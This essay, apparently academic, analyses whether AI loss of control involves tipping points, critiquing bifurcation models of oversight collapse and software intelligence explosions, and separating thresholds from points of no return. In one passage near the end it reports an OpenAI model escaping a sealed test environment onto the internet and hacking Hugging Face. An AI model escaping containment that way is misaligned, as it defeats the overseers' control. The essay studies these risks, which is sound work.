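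They exclude smartphone adoption, which had feedback and lock-in but no sharp threshold. They include the collapse of democracies and the adoption of electric cars, and describe the threshold for electric cars as an "S-curve", a slow start followed by rapid growth and then levelling off. But an S-curve is poor evidence of a threshold, because a product that spreads by word of mouth can follow one however few people buy it first.

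Abrams and colleagues largely agree with the critics' complaint about single points. They say a threshold usually depends on several conditions at once, so the Amazon might survive 50% deforestation in one climate and collapse after 20% in another. They rate thresholds in social systems as the weakest kind, because people can see them coming and shift them. They also count a power grid's collapse as persistent because the grid stays down until engineers repair it. So a society could pass a genuine tipping point while people still had the means to bring it back.

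They then suggest treating all three properties as matters of degree, which is hard to reconcile with using them to decide what counts. But the properties are still useful as questions to ask about the AI accounts.

### What the AI accounts establish

| | Self-reinforcing feedback | Threshold behaviour | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh | Argued for, strength unknown | Assumed | Mostly assumed |
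| Kulveit and colleagues | Argued for in detail, strength unknown | Left as a question | Argued for |
| Sahoo | Argued for, strength taken from studies of other settings | Assumed | Argued for in words, built into the equation |

All three accounts describe plausible loops, but none shows that the gain reaches 1. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) discusses a similar loop, in which a communications failure hampers emergency coordination, which slows repairs and prolongs the failure. It adds that such effects may stay bounded and that responses can dampen them, so anyone who relies on a loop has to establish its direction and strength.

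AI disruption would set off dampening responses too. Workers who lose their jobs can vote for limits on automation, and companies that suffer a breach can improve their security. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the links between economy, state and culture work in both directions. A state can regulate companies, but companies can also lobby the state, as tobacco firms did for decades. This shows that checks can fail, but whether they usually would depends on how strong each influence is, which nobody has measured for AI.

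The threshold has the least support. A sudden change isn't enough to establish one. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple graph in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. But the graph has automation running to completion on a fixed schedule, so wages collapse because automation continues. It doesn't show falling wages causing further falls.

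The case for persistence is better, because automated security forces and the loss of human expertise are specific reasons why people might not regain their influence even if AI stopped advancing. Both would also matter without a threshold, since a gradual, irreversible decline could end as badly as a sudden one. Kulveit and colleagues could therefore drop the idea of tipping points and keep most of their argument, but Kasirzadeh needs a threshold to explain why society would fail to survive a modest shock after surviving so many others.

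## Mathematical models of AI loss of control as a bifurcation

Kasirzadeh's argument depends on a threshold, but she left the mathematics of thresholds to later work. Several researchers have written down equations that might supply it. An equation with a fold proves little by itself, because a modeller can get one by choosing a suitable cubic. A model is better judged by what its symbols stand for, whether its conclusions follow, and whether anyone has measured the quantities they depend on. To represent a point of no return, a model must also include actions people can take, because a point of no return is a loss of useful actions.

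### One threshold and very large losses

Some losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare extreme cases account for much of the total. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to show that a fold in an AI system could produce such losses, and that the chance of a huge loss would then nearly equal the chance of crossing the fold. If so, a regulator could judge the risk of a disaster that has never happened by watching a single parameter.

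The state variable x is some measurable attribute of the system, such as how misaligned it is. The control parameter, a, fluctuates at random. Perrier leaves open what a represents, but it could be the computing power used in training or the intensity of attacks on the system's safeguards. Below a critical value of a, the system rests near x = 0 and does no harm. Above it, that resting state disappears and x jumps to a distant one, where the loss is large.

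Perrier's working example is

V = x³ − ax

where V is a potential, a landscape on which the state rolls downhill. Its slope is 3x² − a, so the state moves at the rate

dx/dt = a − 3x²

and rests wherever 3x² = a. If a is −1, no value of x satisfies this. If a is 3, both x = 1 and x = −1 do, and x = 1 is stable. Raising a through zero therefore creates a stable resting state, when Perrier's account needs one to vanish. Nor is there a safe state below the threshold, where x falls forever.

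Reversing the sign of a would put the safe state on the correct side, but x would then diverge after the crossing, leaving no new stable state from which to calculate the loss. The potential needs an x⁴ term to have a second stable state, as it does for the cubic dx/dt = h + x − x³.

A separate problem is that the proof assumes the new resting state grows without limit as a falls toward the threshold. In the example, the stable state shrinks to zero instead. It is at √(a/3), which is 1 when a = 3, 0.1 when a = 0.03, and zero at the threshold. Later steps of the proof use this square-root form but keep the assumption it contradicts.

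The theorem fails on either version. It equates the chance of a loss above y with the chance that a exceeds the threshold by a certain margin, which shrinks to zero as y grows. If the chance of crossing the threshold were 5%, the chance of a loss above y would therefore approach 5% as y grew, but it must approach zero if the loss is always finite.

With the square root, the margin by which a must pass the threshold grows with the size of the loss instead of shrinking. If the loss is simply x, it exceeds 1 when a exceeds 3, but it exceeds 10 only when a exceeds 300. How often huge losses occur therefore depends on how a is distributed. The fold doesn't create a heavy tail, and in this case it gives the loss a thinner tail than a has.

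A simpler claim still holds. If every crossing of the threshold causes at least a certain loss, and nothing else causes a loss that large, then the probability of such a loss equals the probability of crossing. This is true of any threshold, with or without a fold, and it helps only someone who knows which parameter to watch and where the threshold is. Perrier has no data on either. People appear only in Perrier's closing advice, which is to identify such parameters, monitor them and keep them away from the threshold.

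### Runaway growth and saturation

In popular use, the "AI singularity" is a period in which AI improves itself ever faster and leaves people behind. Shen (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping*, treats it as a tipping point, with the equation

dX/dt = F − aX(1 − pX)(1 − qX)

Shen took this equation from work on climate, where X was a change in temperature. Here X is AI capability. The control parameter F, which rises steadily, is an outside push from sources such as investment, data and computing power. Multiplying out the brackets gives three more terms: a drag proportional to X, a feedback proportional to X² that speeds up growth, and a brake proportional to X³.

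If q is zero, the brake disappears and the equation is quadratic. Once F passes a critical value, the low resting state vanishes in a fold and X reaches infinity in a finite time. Any q above zero gives the system a second, higher resting state. With a = 1, p = 2/3 and q = 1/3, values Shen uses, the resting states at F = 0 are 0, 1.5 and 3, and the middle one is unstable. The lower two meet and disappear when F reaches 0.29. X then climbs from 0.63 to about 3.2, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it nears the higher resting state.

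Shen correctly concludes that runaway growth belongs to the quadratic version and isn't a general feature of tipping, but this is only partly reassuring because the ceiling can be very high. In one of Shen's calculations, the quadratic version reaches infinity after 11.40 units of time. With q at 0.001, which puts the ceiling near 1,000, X still climbs from about 0.5 to more than 300 in the same time. Someone who saw only the rise would find it very hard to tell which version they were in.

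A ceiling protects people only if it lies below the level at which they would lose control. The model can't show whether it does, because nobody has tied X to a real measure of capability. Shen calls X an idealized variable, says that deriving the constants from real conditions is beyond the paper's scope, and presents the whole model as an analogy.

The cubic version also builds in a strong form of irreversibility. In the example, F would have to fall to −0.29 to bring X back down. Cutting F to zero would leave X at 3, so ending all investment in AI would not undo the jump in capability. That might be true, since knowledge can remain after funding ends, but here the result follows from the shape of the equation, and Shen has no observations to support it.

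The model does not include human decisions. F rises on a fixed schedule, and regulation and public resistance appear only in a list of possible brakes, alongside energy shortages and hardware bottlenecks. A reader could add an action, such as holding F below 0.29, and then ask how late someone could take it. Even then, the equation would describe how capable AI becomes and have no variable for human control, so a jump in X would amount to a loss of control only on a further assumption.

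### When oversight itself collapses

Li and Lu (2026), in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, make oversight the state variable. They compare the variety of behaviour that overseers can tell apart with the variety the AI can produce. Call the first the capacity, C, and the second the need, N. Both are in bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of behaviours. The margin, D, is C − N, and it changes at the rate

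dD/dt = ρu − (μ + γσ)C − dN/dt

The terms have these meanings:

- ρu is new capacity. It is the investment in oversight, u, times the capacity that each unit of investment buys, ρ.
- μC is ordinary decay, because staff leave, standards drift and new versions of the AI make old knowledge obsolete.
- γσC is erosion, an extra loss that sets in when capacity falls short of the need. The switch σ goes smoothly from 0, when capacity is well above the need, to 1, when it is well below. The erosion rate γ sets how large the extra loss can get.
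- dN/dt is growth in the need, which rises with the AI's capability and with the range of tasks it does. For a fully capable AI, N is about 10 bits for a thousand tasks and 20 bits for a million.

Sahoo's model of institutional skill had no term for rebuilding what people lose. This one does, so oversight can either hold or collapse.

Erosion is what makes a fold possible. If capacity slips by 1%, ordinary decay has 1% less to work on, which steadies the system. But the slip also turns the erosion switch further on, which speeds up the loss. A fold requires the second effect to outweigh the first, and Li and Lu calculate that this happens when the erosion rate exceeds about

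4 × decay rate × transition width

The transition width is the range of capacity over which the switch turns on, expressed as a fraction of the need. The 4 appears because the switch's slope at its midpoint is one quarter. With a decay rate of 0.1 a year and a width of 0.1, the threshold is 0.04 a year, using an approximation for narrow transitions. Li and Lu's more careful bound gives 0.05, and solving their fold condition numerically gives 0.048.

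Now take an erosion rate of 0.3 a year, well above the threshold, and hold the need constant. If capacity is a multiple of the need, and investment is the capacity it adds each year in the same units, the equation has these resting states:

| Investment per year | Capacity where oversight holds | Border between the two basins | Capacity after collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | none | none | 0.30 |
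| 0.16 | 1.59 | 1.21 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 0.30 | 3.00 | none | none |

At an investment of 0.20, overseers with twice the capacity they need can maintain it. A lasting cut to 0.12 eliminates that equilibrium, and capacity falls toward 0.30. Returning investment to 0.20 then raises capacity only to 0.50. The high-capacity equilibrium disappears when investment falls below a fold at 0.147, and the low-capacity equilibrium disappears when investment rises above a fold at 0.294. Recovery therefore takes about twice the yearly spending that would have prevented the collapse.

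This can happen even if the budget doesn't fall. If the AI goes from a thousand tasks to a million, the need doubles, and an investment that was worth 0.20 is now worth 0.10.

The example also shows that Li and Lu's main test can mislead. They hold that oversight survives if investment more than covers ordinary decay at the point where capacity equals the need, which here means any investment above 0.10. But the test is exact only if erosion switches on abruptly. With a transition width of 0.1, oversight collapses at any investment below 0.147, so an investment of 0.12 would pass the test but fail to prevent collapse.

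The danger from a fold depends on how strong erosion is, and it can be small. At an erosion rate of 0.06, still above the threshold, the two folds are so close together that raising investment about 2% above the level at which oversight collapsed would restore oversight.

Nobody has measured that. Li and Lu say they have not yet verified any of their claims on a real system, and that the productivity of oversight, its decay rate and its erosion rate still need to be calibrated on real organizations. In support of erosion, they cite a finding that training a language model on one narrow task can make it misbehave in many others, but that finding is about the AI and doesn't show that overseers who fall behind lose capacity faster. They also treat the productivity of oversight as constant, and acknowledge that oversight might keep pace indefinitely if AI auditors made its productivity rise with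 AI's capability.

In two trials of peer review at medical journals, a single review caught between 21% and 30% of errors, so missing only 5% would take 8 to 13 independent reviewers. Four large open-source software projects averaged about 1.3 reviewers per change. Li and Lu infer that these projects need at least four times their current oversight.

However, the figures measure a shortfall at one time, not decay or erosion. If they gave the ratio in Li and Lu's test, oversight at those projects should be in the collapsed state, yet people there still review changes. Li and Lu list stable oversight at such a ratio as a result that would refute the test. So either the figures measure something other than that ratio, or the test is wrong.

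### A threshold in the speed of AI progress

Growth models are supported by better data, but they model the pace of AI progress rather than loss of control. They describe what happens when AI takes over AI research. Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that this could cause a software intelligence explosion, in which better software accelerates AI progress without more computing hardware.

The state variable is the quality of the software, usually how much work AI can do with a given amount of computing power. The control parameter is r, the returns to research. If r is 2, each doubling of the total research effort so far doubles software quality twice. In general, doubling the quality requires 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the previous doubling did. But once AI does all the research, doubling the quality also doubles the workforce. Each doubling therefore takes

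2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. For r = 2 the factor is 0.71, so progress speeds up, and for r = 0.5 it is 2, so progress slows down. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. If the first takes three months, the first five take a little over 8 months when r is 2 and nearly 8 years when r is 0.5.

This is a bifurcation if the growth rate is the state variable. Zero growth is then an equilibrium that the system approaches when r is below 1 and moves away from when r is above 1. It isn't a fold bifurcation, because no stable and unstable equilibria collide. There is also no hysteresis, so if r dropped back below 1, progress would start to slow at once, although people would keep their software gains.

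A follow-up study by the research group Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), estimates that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation, at least at first. Its formula also allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, which changes the pace but leaves the threshold at 1. In the model, r falls with each doubling and reaches zero when software is as good as it can get. An explosion therefore ends by itself, though Forethought estimates that software could first reach between a million and 10 quadrillion times its starting efficiency.

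In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for r, based on historical data from three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else interfered, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

Those estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill are cautious about them, arguing that the debate rests on weak data and misspecified models, and they want targeted experiments instead. People have therefore estimated r, unlike Li and Lu's erosion rate, but the estimates don't settle whether r is above or below 1.

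Even a precise value of r might not be enough to predict whether an intelligence explosion would occur. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the condition for an explosion depends on whether research labour can substitute for computing power. If it can easily, a growing AI workforce can keep accelerating progress. If the two are poor substitutes, a fixed stock of hardware limits how much useful research any number of AI researchers can do. An explosion would then require returns so high that a constant number of human researchers could have caused one without AI. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on substitutability mixed, because nobody knows whether the experiments that matter must grow as the largest AI systems do.

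Another objection to these models, from Ord (2026) in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is that the simple equations reach infinity in a finite time when r is above 1. This happens because they treat improvement as continuous, whereas real AI systems improve in cycles. Each cycle has a generation time, the time one round of improvements takes to feed into the next.

Ord discusses an old example in which the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes half a year, and so on, reaching infinity after four years. If no cycle could take less than three months, about as long as some training runs take now, the system would complete four doublings in the first three and three-quarter years and nine by the end of year five, a 512-fold improvement. Ord proves that growth can't reach infinity in finite time if the generation time has a minimum, however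 large the gain per cycle, though it can still be faster than exponential.

AI hasn't crossed the growth threshold yet. The formula assumes that AI does all the research, but Chan and colleagues report that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of research and development work at the AI developer Anthropic with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. They think the productivity gains are still too small to set off an explosion but are probably getting close to that level.

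Forethought's scenario excludes human action by assumption, with no pauses for people to understand the new systems, make them safe or check the legal risks. Chan et al. and Ord both discuss such measures, including limits on how fast capabilities may rise. In Ord's mathematics, an enforced three-month wait between generations would have the same effect as a three-month training run that can't be shortened. Crossing r = 1 therefore doesn't by itself end people's influence, but none of these equations covers whether people could still impose a wait.

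### Putting people inside the model

A critic could say that the distinction between the two kinds of "too late" exists only because these models leave people out. Governments, laboratories and overseers are part of the system, so a full model would include their budgets, skills and habits, and their loss of influence would appear as a boundary in the dynamics. The canoe example seems to support this, since the balance point at 150 metres appears once the model includes the paddler.

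This is the best objection to the distinction, and it is right that there would be a boundary. But the boundary would usually be the edge of a basin of attraction, or of the region from which people can still steer to safety, and neither is a bifurcation. A system can cross the edge of a basin without any change in its resting states.

In the oversight example, suppose investment is 0.20 and several senior staff resign together, cutting capacity from 1.15 to 1.05. The resting states are still at 0.50 and 2.00, and the border between them is still at 1.10. Capacity is now below the border, so it will fall to 0.50.

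The border also moves when the available actions change. Li and Lu argue that oversight cannot recover after a single crossing, even if investment would be enough in the long run. That is true only if the overseers keep investment at the same level. If they can raise it to 0.25, with the resignations and the AI unchanged, the border drops to 1.00 and a capacity of 1.05 recovers. If they can raise it to 0.30, there is no border and they can recover from any starting point.

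The critic might then add the budget decision to the model, along with every other human decision. Such a model would predict what will happen, but it couldn't be used to measure anyone's influence, because that requires comparing acting with not acting and the model allows only one course of action. To find a point of no return, the modeller has to leave some action open, and the answer depends on which one.

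In Li and Lu's model, a bifurcation can coincide with a point of no return, because oversight is also what people use to keep control. Suppose a regulator already spends all it can, and the growing need for oversight reduces what its budget is worth from 0.15 to 0.14. At 0.15, a regulator that starts with enough capacity can keep oversight adequate for as long as conditions stay the same. At 0.14, the resting state that made this possible has disappeared in a fold bifurcation, and no spending within the regulator's means can keep capacity above the need permanently. The regulator therefore loses its influence over that outcome at the same budget as the bifurcation, but only if it has no other way to act. Barring the AI from some of its tasks, for example, would reduce the need for oversight and might restore the resting state.

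## How arguments slide from one meaning to the other

Climate writers conflated the two kinds of "too late" well before AI writers did. By 2006, almost every article on the climate used the term "tipping point". That year, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt published *Runaway tipping points of no return*, an essay whose title deliberately jumbles runaway change, tipping points and points of no return. The essay distinguishes these ideas from one another and from feedback.

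Schmidt stresses that feedback need not run away. If the loop gain is constant and below 1, then

total change = initial change ÷ (1 − gain)

A gain of 0.5 doubles the initial change. A gain of 0.9 makes it ten times as large, which could be disastrous, but the growth still stops. The total change grows without limit only if the gain is 1 or more, and Schmidt puts the gain for the Earth's climate below 1.

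Schmidt treats the point of no return as a question of time scale. Aerosol pollution falls within weeks of a cut in emissions. Arctic summer sea ice might collapse at a threshold and still recover after a decade or so in a cooling world. (Kopp and colleagues now doubt that the ice amplifies its own decline, but the example still shows how a system could tip and return.) Carbon dioxide, however, is very unlikely to fall to its preindustrial level for centuries. So the climate has already passed a point of no return in what he calls a minimal sense, and this didn't require a tipping point. When a species dies out after crossing a threshold, the tipping point is also a point of no return.

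### Hansen's ten years

Earlier in 2006, the climate scientist James Hansen had warned that people probably had only ten years left in which serious action could prevent dangerous interference with the climate, and he called this a tipping point. Schmidt explains that Hansen meant emissions would have to start leaving their usual path within about ten years to keep warming below the level he considered dangerous, not that the climate would jump in 2016. About half a degree of further warming was already very hard to avoid, because power stations and other infrastructure last for decades and the carbon cycle and the climate respond slowly. Schmidt therefore reads the claim as being about "the human-climate system" and not the physical climate alone.

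Hansen's ten-year deadline depends partly on a physical threshold. He set his danger level to protect the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica, which would not regrow on a human time scale. That threshold defines the outcome to avoid, but the deadline is ten years because societies change slowly and carbon and heat move slowly through the climate system. A cheap way of removing carbon dioxide from the air would postpone the deadline without making the ice sheets any less fragile.

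### Four inferences with a missing premise

Each of the following arguments becomes valid once someone adds the premises in italics. People usually leave them out.

**From feedback to runaway change**

1. A change in the system causes further change in the same direction.
2. *Each round of further change is at least as large as the one before, and nothing stops the process.*
3. So the change will run away.

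The second premise is about the loop's strength, so evidence that a loop exists doesn't support it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this strength for AI research as a "reproduction number", like the one used for epidemics. An outbreak fades if each case causes, on average, fewer than one new case. For AI, the number compares how much AI speeds up the research behind its successors with how much harder further progress becomes. Self-amplifying improvement begins when the number passes 1, which isn't tied to any particular level of intelligence.

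"Runaway" can also mislead in the other direction, because ruling out a mathematical singularity doesn't show that people could keep up. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed delay between an improvement in AI software and its use in further research. As in Ord's proof, the quality of the software then never becomes infinite in finite time. But if the returns to research, r, are above 1, each delay period eventually raises quality to roughly the power r. With r at 1.386, the paper's illustrative value, software that was a million times better than at the start would be about 200 million times better one delay later.

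**From a threshold to helplessness**

1. The system has crossed a tipping point.
2. *No action open to people can still prevent the outcome or undo it.*
3. So there is nothing they can do.

Responders who assumed that control could never be regained once a threshold was crossed would give up on incidents they could have contained. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides catastrophic losses of control over AI into those where regaining control would be "extremely costly" and those where it would be "impossible". He recommends actively containing and neutralizing the threat in the first case, and investing immediately in resilience in the second, to restrict what an AI could attack. Chin and colleagues add that people may be able to recover from a loss of control, but only if they have systems at every relevant level that can absorb failures, reset and rebuild.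 Crossing the same threshold could therefore leave one society helpless but not another.

Some definitions of the singularity assume that once AI's growth sustains itself, humans can no longer control it. *Artificial Intelligence as Monism* (2026) describes the singularity hypothesis as the claim that AI will reach a threshold beyond which its growth becomes "self-perpetuating and no longer subject to human direction". But growth could perpetuate itself in data centres that a government can still switch off, so evidence that growth is self-perpetuating isn't evidence that it is beyond human direction. In the writer Vernor Vinge's definition, as given in the University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026), machines that surpass people start improving themselves, and progress accelerates too fast for humans to predict or control. This definition connects the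 two claims by adding a premise about speed, which one could compare with how fast people can respond.

A metaphor can hide the same step. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who said in 2025 that humanity was "on" and "past" the event horizon, respectively. It explains the horizon as a point of no return that stands for AI able to improve itself. In physics, an event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and nothing inside it can escape, even at the speed of light. It limits what a traveller can do, but the traveller might notice nothing special on crossing it. Anyone who says that AI has passed its event horizon because it has started improving itself is assuming that nobody can stop the improvement.

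**From a deadline to a threshold**

1. After a certain date, people can no longer prevent the outcome.
2. *They lose their chance because the system crosses a tipping point on that date.*
3. So the system has a tipping point on that date.

Hansen didn't make this inference, but it is easy to draw from his words. It can mislead even people who reject its conclusion. A sceptic who searched the climate record for a jump in 2016 and found none might decide that the deadline was imaginary. Hansen never claimed there would be a jump. The deadline could still be wrong, but showing that would require disputing how long power stations last, how fast emissions can fall or how much warming is dangerous.

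**From a threshold to a timely warning**

1. The system is approaching a tipping point.
2. *The approach produces a signal that people can detect.*
3. *They detect it early enough to act before their last chance.*
4. So people will get a warning in time.

The signal might be a statistical change, such as slower recovery from small disturbances. Some systems may not produce this signal. Even when it appears, it may come too late if the response lag, the time from deciding to act until the action takes effect, is too long.

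Li and colleagues quantify this for a different kind of warning, evidence that AI progress is accelerating toward an explosion. Their idealized observer sees every improvement as it arrives and knows the initial pace. If each improvement makes the software 10% better, the observer needs about 29 improvements, by their formula, to distinguish explosive growth from steady exponential growth with a 5% chance of error either way. On their illustrative values, the 29th arrives after about 11 months on average, and the explosion after about 17. A regulator that can act within three months still has time at that point, but one that needs a year would have had to start by about month five, before the evidence came in. If each improvement instead doubles the software's quality, about 8 are enough, but the eighth arrives after about 17 months, only two months before the explosion. Li and colleagues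 intend these dates as illustrations, not forecasts, and a real observer would see less.

### Three meanings of "irreversible"

Many slides from a threshold to helplessness happen inside the word "irreversible", which can mean any of these:

- **It doesn't reverse by itself.** A room stays hot for as long as someone leaves the heating on.
- **It doesn't reverse when the cause is removed.** A gust capsizes a dinghy, and the dinghy stays upside down after the wind drops.
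- **No available action can reverse it.** The dinghy has sunk in deep water, and nobody has the equipment to raise it.

Hysteresis makes a change irreversible in the second sense, but a strategic point of no return for undoing that change requires irreversibility in the third. The crew of a capsized dinghy can often right it, so anyone who argues from hysteresis that "we can never go back" also needs to show that nobody can reverse the change.

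The third sense doesn't imply the second either. Suppose a factory pollutes a river that flows into another country. The river would run clean within a year if the factory closed, but a town downstream in that country can't close it. The pollution is therefore irreversible by any action available to the town, even though it would reverse if its cause were removed. The factory's own government can close the factory, so for that government the pollution is reversible.

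Claims of irreversibility need to specify a time scale. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models human dependence on AI. In the strict version of the model, human capability that has fallen to zero stays there even if people remove all the AI. In a version where people keep some capacity to learn, capability recovers once the AI is removed, but getting halfway takes about 2,000 of the model's time units, far longer than institutions plan for. Someone planning for the next few decades could call both losses irreversible, though only the first is permanent within the model. Both results also consider only one action, removing the AI. If people could also relearn the lost skills from old textbooks, neither result would show that the loss was irreversible in the third sense.

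### Passages from writing about AI

In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, a cyberattack "is the tipping point" in a slide toward "unrecoverable collapse". Those words alone don't explain why crossing a threshold would leave people unable to recover. She supplies most of the missing premise when she describes the aftermath, in which governments are struggling with crises at home, infrastructure has failed, and the capacity for a coordinated global response "becomes critically undermined". This claim about what people can do explains why they might not repair the damage, but it is somewhat weaker than she needs, because an undermined capacity could recover. Her scenario is suitably cautious and ends with recovery "extremely challenging" and irreversible collapse only a possibility, whereas her general hypothesis describes the collapse as unrecoverable.

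Shorter accounts can omit that step. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes accumulative loss of control as a build-up of threats and vulnerabilities to a trigger point, "at which point control is lost". This description doesn't explain why reaching the trigger point should cause the loss of control.

Shen's *A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping* makes this slide when it interprets the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good argued that a machine far cleverer than any person could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Shen quotes the whole passage, then lists the first machine as a tipping or bifurcation point and the "last invention"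 as irreversibility. But Good meant that people wouldn't need to invent anything else, not that they couldn't undo what they had made, and his proviso leaves open whether they would be in control.

A more generous reading would also draw on Good's expectation that human intelligence will be "left far behind", since a lead that keeps growing would be hard to reverse. But that would need an argument, and Good's proviso concerns the very point in question. The slip barely affects the rest of the paper, because the irreversibility in Shen's model comes from its equation, not from Good. Shen also does not infer runaway change from feedback, and concludes that tipping can end at a finite level.

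The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) uses "point of no return" loosely. The interviewer introduces a scheme for warning policymakers about loss of control over AI "before we hit the point of no return". Ritika Verma, one of the scheme's designers, explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether the situation can theoretically be reversed. At Level 3 people can still intervene and correct course, but at Level 4 they may start to lose that ability. She means reversed by people, so her whole explanation is about human agency and doesn't require a tipping point.

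The underlying report, *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), defines Level 4 by widespread incidents in deployed systems, several warning signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. Ineffective corrective measures appear only at Level 5. But a company might have many harmful incidents and still be able to withdraw the model the same afternoon, or have very few and be unable to withdraw it because hospitals depend on it. Using incidents to judge whether people can still intervene therefore requires evidence that the two are correlated. The designers of the levels don't assume that a warning will always come in time. In the interview, Mariami Tkeshelashvili worries most about a loss of control so slow that people notice it only after they can no longer act.

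The clearest slide is in the magazine Noema, where Nathan Gardels, in *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* (2026), reports an interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Gardels writes that, in Russell's view, AI has now crossed a long-feared threshold, beyond which a system will achieve its objectives whether or not people share them. Russell's quoted words are different. He says that these "are not sharp transitions", and that an earlier transition comes before the loss of control. It occurs when

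time until loss of control < time needed to solve the control problem

and most people he talks to think it has already happened. That is a judgement about two lead times, like Hansen's. It doesn't put the world past the loss-of-control transition itself, which Russell describes as the stage "where we no longer have a say in what happens".

Gardels could reply that a gradual transition may begin long before it is complete, and that by "entered" he means only that it has begun. But his opening example, an OpenAI model that hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face, doesn't settle whether it has. According to the University of Sydney article, the model got out of a sealed test environment and onto the open internet. This is a serious failure of containment, but it falls short of people having no say.

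Russell's earlier transition may not be a point of no return. Suppose loss of control is six years away and a solution needs eight. If governments then delayed the most dangerous AI work by three years while safety research continued, loss of control would be nine years away, which would leave enough time for the solution. Gardels reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both said they want to stop if everyone else does. The transition may well be final for a researcher who can't influence either company or any government, but it isn't final for governments able to arrange a joint halt.

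### Complacent before, fatalistic after

In Schmidt's view, the climate has many thresholds, from the scale of a small ecosystem to that of the planet, and continued warming will carry it past more and more of them. Some damage therefore comes early, and there is usually something left to save. People who picture a single tipping point may think that nothing will happen until they reach it, or that nothing they do afterwards will help. He says this encourages an outlook both "cavalier and fatalistic".

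A version of the first mistake appears in Gardels's article. The head of an AI company told Russell that governments won't intervene effectively until there is a "Chernobyl-scale disaster", and called such a disaster the best case because the alternative was a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe later. A government that waits for the smaller disaster is betting that it will come first and leave enough time to act. The government may also be losing options while it waits. Schmidt similarly pointed out that the power stations people were choosing in 2006 would determine emissions for decades, whether or not anything in the climate had tipped.

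Fatalism can also change the outcome. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that people may treat the technological singularity as inevitable or already under way long before any technical threshold. They could respond by restraining AI, or they could ignore the warnings and carry on. *Artificial Intelligence as Monism* warns that institutions may assume too early that AI has the comprehensive intelligence of the singularity, and hand important decisions to systems that are still limited and brittle. If officials stopped overseeing AI because they mistakenly believed control was already lost, their decision could cause that loss.

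## Whether the threshold and the last chance to act coincide

A system that has just crossed a threshold has often barely moved, so a quick enough reversal can still save it. But most reversals aren't quick. For a group with a particular action open to it,

last useful decision = time of the threshold + rescue window − response lag

The rescue window is the time after the threshold during which the action would still work if it took effect immediately. The response lag is the delay between deciding to act and the action taking effect. The last chance to act comes after the threshold if the window is longer than the lag, before it if the lag is longer, and at the threshold only if the two happen to be equal.

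### The window after a fold

Li, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *Time-Dependent Saddle Node Bifurcation*, calculate the window for about the simplest equation that has a fold:

dX/dτ = p − λX²

Here X is the state variable, τ is time, and the control parameter p falls at a constant rate V. The curvature λ sets how strongly the X² term pulls X down. While p is positive, X has a stable resting state at √(p/λ) and an unstable one at −√(p/λ). The two meet and vanish when p reaches zero, and from then on X falls whatever its value.

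At first it falls slowly. Just past the threshold both p and X are close to zero, so the rate of change is tiny and the system lingers near the place where its resting state used to be. Once X is well below zero, the X² term takes over and X plunges. It reaches minus infinity at a time that Li, Ye and colleagues call the point of no return, which comes after the threshold by about

2.338 × (λV)^(−1/3)

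With a curvature of 1, the window is 23.4 time units at a drift speed of 0.001 and 11.7 at 0.008, so a drift eight times as fast only halves the window.

One example comes from laboratory experiments on yeast. Repeated dilution thins the population until it can no longer sustain itself and begins to crash. A biologist can still save it at that stage by quickly adding enough cells.

The formula gives the latest time for someone whose power to reverse the drift is unlimited. Li, Ye and colleagues say that the reversal must be rapid, and since X is already infinite at their point of no return, any real rescue has to come sooner. How much sooner depends on the action. For a curvature of 1 and a speed of 0.001, the same equation gives these limits:

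| Action, taking effect at once | Latest moment it works, in time units after the threshold |
|---|---|
| Stop the drift and hold p where it is | 0 |
| Turn the drift around, so that p rises as fast as it fell | 10.2 |
| Return p to its level 10 time units before the threshold | 16.5 |
| Return p to its level 40 time units before the threshold | 19.0 |
| Return p to any level, however high | 23.4 |

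Stopping the drift after the threshold fails because p stays below zero, where there is no resting state. Returning p to its level 10 time units before the threshold restores both resting states, with the unstable one at −0.1. This works only if x is still above −0.1, and x falls past that point after 16.5 time units. The last chance to act is different in every row, even though the system has only one threshold.

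The equation describes the system only near a fold. In a system with a second stable state, such as dx/dt = h + x − x³, x would settle there instead of running off to infinity. Someone able to push the control parameter past the other fold could then bring the system back much later. The shift may therefore still be reversible after the 23.4 time units available to prevent it have passed.

### How far and for how long

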